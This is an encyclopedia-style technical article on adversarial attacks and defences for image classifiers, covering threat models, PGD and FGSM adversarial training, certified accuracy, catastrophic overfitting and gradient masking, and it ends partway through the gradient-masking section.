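# Adversarial Training and Certified Robustness for Image Classifiers

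## Adversarial perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Most of this work uses one of two kinds of defence. Adversarial training trains the network on images altered to fool it. Certified training makes it possible to prove, for many individual images, that no small change will alter the label. A less common approach builds a generative model of each class and picks the class whose model best explains the image.

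### From pixels to labels

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

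$$\ell(z, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss is near 0 when the network gives the right class nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward 0. Training computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

An attacker can hold a network's parameters fixed and change an image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss. *Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a set of notes on a tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, gives an example in which ResNet-50, a standard network, labels a photograph of a pig as "hog" with a probability of 0.996 (a loss of 0.0039). The attack takes thirty gradient steps, with a cap of 2/255 on the total change to any pixel value. Afterwards the network labels the picture "wombat" with a probability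 of 0.9999 and gives "hog" a probability of about 1 in 740,000. The change is an adversarial perturbation, the altered image is an adversarial example, and the procedure of repeated gradient steps under a cap is projected gradient descent (PGD).

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial perturbations in deep networks. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and made the image network AlexNet label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". Random noise was much less harmful in their tests on two small networks for handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen for each network, caused errors on every image. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly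 readable, left accuracy at 51%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why the direction of a perturbation matters so much. If a unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results, then raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative one by ε increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96 times $m$. If the signs of the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7 times $m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for one well-chosen step to greatly reduce their accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues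 (2017) reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a single step of this kind, with ε = 0.3, cut the accuracy of an undefended digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust has a definite meaning only under a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). They point out that a defence without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, the latter because an attacker without limits could replace the whole picture.

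Most threat models for images limit the size of the perturbation. Writing $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th pixel value, there are four common measures of size:

- L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- L0 is the number of changed pixels. (It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

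A perturbation that raises one grey pixel by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4 has an L∞ size of 0.4, an L2 size of 0.5, an L1 size of 0.7 and an L0 size of 2. The budget, written ε, is the largest size the threat model allows.

Five datasets recur in the literature, and the perturbation budgets below are set by convention rather than derived from a principle. Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST budget. The SVHN budget comes from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), and the rest are the public leaderboard settings from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

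| Dataset | Images | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28, greyscale | L∞ 0.3 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, 32×32, colour | L∞ 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32×32, colour | L∞ 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format with 100 classes | L∞ 8/255; L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes | L∞ 4/255 |

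A budget should allow only changes that preserve what the picture shows. MNIST can have a budget nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and people easily read the digits through changes that would ruin a photograph. But with an L∞ budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so high accuracy at such a budget (Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70% at 0.7) can only mean that the attack was weak.

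Small norm bounds also exclude many changes that leave a picture's content alone. Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it by a pixel, can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited", but they argue that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, so this kind of robustness is necessary even if it is not sufficient.

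The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must work from the network's outputs, or build perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, consider the black-box attacker more realistic, but evaluations mostly assume the white-box one, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. The choice greatly affects the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack a defended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network itself, 64.2% when it used an independently trained copy, and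 86.0% when it used a copy without the defence, so the last test alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

### Bounds from above and below

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. True robustness is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Croce and colleagues note that computing true robustness exactly is NP-hard for norm-bounded perturbations, even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. In practice, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

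One way to measure resistance is to attack the classifier and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Some papers use the same term for the true value, the share it would label correctly under every allowed perturbation. A successful attack produces a perturbation that fools the classifier, but a failed attack may have missed one that a better search would find. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower.

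The other side is proof. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified accuracy, is the share of test images for which someone has proved that the classifier gives the right label under every allowed perturbation. Here the asymmetry runs the opposite way. A proof is final, but a failed proof may only mean that the method was too crude or ran out of time. Since leaving the image alone is one of the options open to an attacker, the four quantities line up:

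certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Gowal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten eight for which PGD misses a perturbation that changes the classification. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation found. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two. An evaluation with PGD would therefore count the network as robust on this image, but no correct method could certify it, because a successful perturbation exists.

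For a CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained with provable bounds, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 34.77% and certified accuracy was 32.04%. The difference is 273 of the 10,000 test images, for which PGD found no adversarial example but robustness was not proved. For their MNIST network at 0.1, the figures were 97.89% and 97.77%, a difference of twelve images. The certified figure also depends on the method of proof. Gowal and colleagues obtained 97.77% with a computationally intensive solver that can in principle settle every case. The interval bounds they had used in training require much less computation but certified only 97.08% on the same network, so they failed to certify at least 69 robust images.

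These gaps are small because the training aimed at making proofs easy. In the same comparison, an MNIST network with ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 98.66% at 0.1, but the solver could not establish a useful lower bound within its time limit. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but the proof method cannot settle the question. Occasionally the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs coincide. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples at 0.1 for 4.38% of one MNIST classifier's test images and proved it robust on all the others, so its true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

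Croce and colleagues judged that, for larger networks, attacks usually estimate robustness much more accurately than proofs do. Their leaderboard, RobustBench, records only robust accuracy, measured mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

### What one budget implies about another

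All of these measures are relative to a threat model, and it is easy to forget how different two threat models can be when both say "small". A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget, on the other hand, can spend all of it on a single value and change it by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits. Some examples:

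| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ | L2 | Within L∞ 8/255? | Within L2 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes | No |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Every value by 2.25/255 | 0.009 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | No | No |

The perturbations in the first and last rows have almost the same Euclidean length, although one is a faint pattern over the whole picture and the other is a single white dot.

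Neither allowed set contains the other, so resistance to one guarantees only limited resistance to the other. A network that withstands every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 must also withstand every L2 perturbation of length 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget. One that withstands every L2 perturbation of length 0.5 must also withstand L∞ perturbations of about 2.3/255. An L∞ guarantee would cover the whole L2 budget only if ε were 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image grey.

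Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. If a defence claims to resist L2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful L∞ attack is useful to know about but does not refute that claim.

Networks could still resist more than geometry guarantees, but early reports disagreed on whether they did. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only against L∞ perturbations, kept quite good accuracy under L2 attacks as large as 4.5. Schott and colleagues, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), found the L∞-trained defence highly susceptible to L2 and L0 perturbations.

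Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Attacks, and the shared benchmarks that rely on them, give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and proofs about the trained network give a lower bound. Tests with unseen attacks, meaning kinds of perturbation not used in training, directly measure whether resistance carries over to them. Scaling experiments help show whether larger networks and more data would improve robustness, and human judgements help establish whether an altered image still deserves its original label. Theorems can show that no defence can achieve certain goals, but their assumptions may not hold for real images.

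## Training on the strongest perturbations an attack can find

The first form of adversarial training mixed clean and altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for a copy altered by a single gradient step against the current network. This cut the error rate on such copies, with ε = 0.25, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the altered images. Mądry and colleagues, in work posted in 2017 and published in 2018, trained only on altered images, using the most damaging perturbation that a many-step attack could find for each image.

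### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues state the aim as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $(x, y)$ for an image and its label, $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images. The inner maximization is the attacker's task of finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the defender's task of choosing parameters that keep this highest loss low. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

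If the highest loss for an image under any allowed perturbation is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class always receives more than half the probability, which guarantees that no attack within the threat model can change the label. However, nobody can compute this inner maximum exactly for a large network, and an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

### One gradient step or many

The cheapest attack treats the loss as if it were linear around the image, so that the earlier argument about weighted sums applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. The loss then rises most if every pixel value changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

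$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation, and for logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of the pixels, it finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes between the original image and the edge of the allowed set, so the best direction at the original image can be a poor one farther away.

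PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each of them:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_S$ moves a perturbation that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, it clips each value to between −ε and ε. If ε is 8/255, one pixel value has risen by 7/255, and the next step would add 2/255, the projection cuts the total from 9/255 to 8/255. Implementations also keep the altered pixels between 0 and 1. The attack begins at a random point of the allowed set, so repeated runs explore different parts of it.

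One iteration of Mądry and colleagues' training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take a step of size α in the direction of its sign, and project. Repeat this 7 times for CIFAR-10 (with steps of 2/255) or 40 times for MNIST (with steps of 0.01).
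4. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

One random start per image is enough during training, because the image gets a new one on every later pass through the data.

### What Danskin's theorem does and does not justify

The last of these steps treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1966, gives conditions under which this shortcut is legitimate. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss on one image under perturbation $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$.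 Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes in a direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta^*)$. In that case a small enough training step on the worst version of the image does lower the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero.

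Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, so their gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because the points where it happens take up no volume, and training should almost never land on one. PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the global one. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point, so training at least makes progress against that set. This argument is less convincing when the attack finds weaker perturbations. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a gradient taken at a perturbation far from the worst one can produce a misleading parameter update, and that in practice people usually stop the attack early.

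A subtler problem arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a one-line counterexample. Let $g(\theta, \delta) = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ this loss is already at its minimum, and every $\delta$ is a worst perturbation because all of them give a loss of zero. If we pick $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so gradient descent moves $\theta$ below zero and the worst-case loss rises, however small the step. The original proof established only that the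 worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but at a kink it can also rise in the opposite direction.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points on the same image typically end far apart with similar losses, so near-ties are common even if exact ties are not. A finite step that defeats one perturbation can then leave another more harmful than before. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (layers that rescale activations using each batch's statistics). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the shortcut is therefore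 mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Since the loss of a deep network is not concave in the pixels, an attack that only follows the gradient upward could easily stop at a poor local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For every image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers. However, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them. This suggests that the loss has many separate local maxima with nearly equal values.

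From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much higher peaks than PGD does, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network trained to withstand PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compared this robustness to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time.

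One limit of this evidence, which they acknowledge, is that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could still exist. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a peak, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. A peak that only one start in a million reaches would very probably have gone unnoticed, and an attacker needs only one such peak. PGD does sometimes miss successful perturbations, as it did on Gowal and colleagues' handwritten eight.

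Cevher also argues that maximizing cross-entropy produces weak attacks, because the perturbation with the highest loss may not change the predicted label. With three classes, for example, one perturbation might leave the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and the others with 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is still correct. Another might give the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, which makes the prediction wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first perturbation, even though it causes no error. Cevher instead proposes maximizing, for each wrong class separately, the amount by which its logit exceeds that of the correct class, and keeping the best result.

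### Network size and the failure of one-step training

An ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of its boundary, while a robust one has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image on that side, which may require a much more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust networks to need more capacity, and tested this by varying the size of their networks.

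On MNIST they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits perfectly well from clean images learned nothing under PGD training and ended up giving every image the same label. Larger ones did learn, and the loss under attack kept falling as they grew. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider:

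| CIFAR-10 network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM, 8/255 | Under 20-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

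With PGD training on CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1 points. So the larger network mainly reduced how much the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

In the rows for FGSM training, PGD fooled both networks on every test image, yet both classified FGSM images better than clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported the same effect on ImageNet, where a network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255. The paper named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recognize the change and infer the label from it. A label counts as leaked when the network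 classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but misclassifies it after a corresponding attack that did not.

In their experiments, label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label, for example when it stepped toward the class the network considered least likely. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even for attacks computed without true labels, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step perturbations. Removing the leak did not produce a robust network. When Kurakin and colleagues trained with the least-likely-class step, accuracy under that one-step attack at 8/255 was about 74%, but an iterated version of the attack reduced it to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. They also trained on iterated attacks, saw no benefit, and suggested that much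 larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues did succeed in training on iterated attacks, though on smaller images with far fewer classes.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives Mądry and colleagues' main results. The black-box rows use perturbations computed on another network. The logit-margin attack runs PGD on a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the wrong classes.

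| Attack | MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training, one start | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Logit margin | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Black-box: FGSM on an independently trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| Black-box: PGD on an independently trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
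| Black-box: logit margin on an independently trained copy | 97.0% | 78.7% |
| Black-box: FGSM on a different architecture | 95.4% | not reported |
| Black-box: PGD on an undefended copy | not reported | 86.0% |

On MNIST, the longer attack with 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than a single 40-step run did, which amounts to 390 more misclassified test images. Some starts can succeed where others fail even though the losses are tightly clustered, because a narrow cluster can lie across the boundary between a right and a wrong label. Later attacks lowered the figures for both networks further. Mądry and colleagues called their own CIFAR-10 results "still far from satisfactory", and later training methods achieved considerably higher robust accuracy on that dataset.

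The MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect its weights, and they describe what it had learned in an appendix. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, the network used only 3, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes $\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel $x$ rather than detecting edges or strokes. Its output is zero for every pixel darker than the threshold $\beta/\alpha$, so a perturbation of at most ε cannot change the output for a pixel that starts more than ε below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.3, for instance, an attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3 and the filter still outputs zero.

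Thresholding works because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so most of them lie far from any sensible threshold. Photographs have no such gap, which probably explains part of the difference between 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Thresholding also fits their finding that accuracy on MNIST drops sharply once the attack's budget slightly exceeds the 0.3 used in training. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when they built the same features into a network by hand and trained it without attacks, a simple PGD attack fooled it on all test images. How well the adversarially trained MNIST network resists L2 perturbations is in dispute.

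### The cost, and the return of one-step training

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes about eight such passes for every one in ordinary training. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the difference on two GPUs. Training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours with clean images and 9.1 hours with seven-step PGD. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours.

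One way to save time is "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, so the method updates both at once. It repeats each batch several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. Training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier this way still took more than ten hours.

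Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that "free" training worked mainly because each attack started from a leftover perturbation instead of from the clean image. If so, FGSM might work too, given a different starting point. Their method picks a random perturbation within the budget, takes one signed gradient step, and clips the result. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts:

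| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| The same with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| The same with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

They also used an exact solver to verify robustness for a small MNIST network. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with one-step attacks and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. The solver was too slow at a budget of 0.3 and on larger datasets.

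Wong and colleagues presented their method as equal to PGD training, comparing its 46.06% robust accuracy with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. Their own rerun of PGD training, in the last row, scored 4.6 points higher than their method. Their method reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. But PGD training needed only 17.5 minutes to reach 45% when it also used a smaller network than the original, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic, as their method did. Replacing seven steps with one therefore accounts for less than a factor of three of the speed-up.

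One-step training also works for L2 perturbations. Goodwin and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 training time from 9.1 hours to 2.9 by taking a single normalized gradient step from a random start instead of seven steps. The resulting network did better than the seven-step network against small perturbations but worse against large ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table above all come from runs in which the network became fairly robust at first, and then its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, often within a single pass through the data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10, around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under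 FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so measuring only FGSM accuracy would have made the network seem much more robust.

A random start delays the collapse but does not remove its cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but that robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the budget fixed and trained for longer, and found that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to around the 70th.

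Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε up or down, so training includes no changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to exactly ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety is not essential. They argue instead that a random start followed by clipping helps by making the perturbation shorter. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, its typical Euclidean length is the same as if every value had changed by about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start, when they stopped both before any collapse.

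Length matters because FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, and this approximation is better over short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the loss is perfectly linear. The cosine dropped abruptly during the collapse. The loss had become so curved around each image that the single step no longer produced harmful perturbations, so the network was training on weak ones. They proposed a penalty on misaligned gradients, called GradAlign, which prevented the collapse at larger budgets too. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different interpretation, in which successful runs do overfit but recover. In one of its experiments, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust because it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever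 a collapse began.

Two papers from 2026 extend this explanation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that a network will later respond to it with a chosen label. It argues that one-step perturbations act as weak triggers that differ from class to class, an idea close to the older one of label leaking. It takes its remedies from research on removing backdoors, such as retraining or reinitializing part of the network and penalizing abnormally large weights.

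Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved both its current parameters and a running average of past parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% under attack. Along a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Since the training loss hardly changes in this direction, gradient descent does very little to pull the parameters back.

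Pan's proposed remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each pass through the data, and to resume training from the averaged parameters if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. The threshold has to fall within a narrow range, because healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and the first bad pass of every collapse showed a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one pass later, after the collapse had corrupted the averaged parameters, and the run ended at 7.9%.

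Pan combines these resets with a loss that penalizes differences between the logits of the clean and attacked images. The comparison figures come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which tested 21 methods under one protocol. All are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, measured on the version of each network that did best on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still score well above zero. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

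| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Best earlier one-step method | 50.10% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

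Averaging the parameters adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so PGD training with averaging is the right baseline. One-step training matches this baseline on CIFAR-10 and does slightly better on the other two datasets, and each run takes 1.05 hours instead of about 2.

The evidence that resets prevent the collapse is weaker than the accuracy results. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. A reset occurred in only one of the four runs with resets enabled and in none on the other datasets, so the gains on those datasets must come from the loss. Resets also do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan diagnosed the problem, because the average eventually drifts there too. In one run, robustness disappeared on the test images while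 accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, and Pan knows of no check on held-out images that would have caught this kind of failure.

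## How far accuracy under attack can be trusted

A network that withstands PGD may still fall to an attack that nobody has tried on it, just as a network can withstand one-step attacks after catastrophic overfitting and have no resistance to PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

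### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points toward perturbations that cause misclassification. Gradient masking is any property of a defence that makes the gradient useless for finding these perturbations while they still exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rounding an undefended network's logits to very fine steps hardly changes its labels and leaves it as easy to fool as before. But a tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the rounded logits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get round this by removing the rounding step or by estimating the slope from the outputs at points farther apart.

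Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The causes were of three kinds, and each had a remedy:

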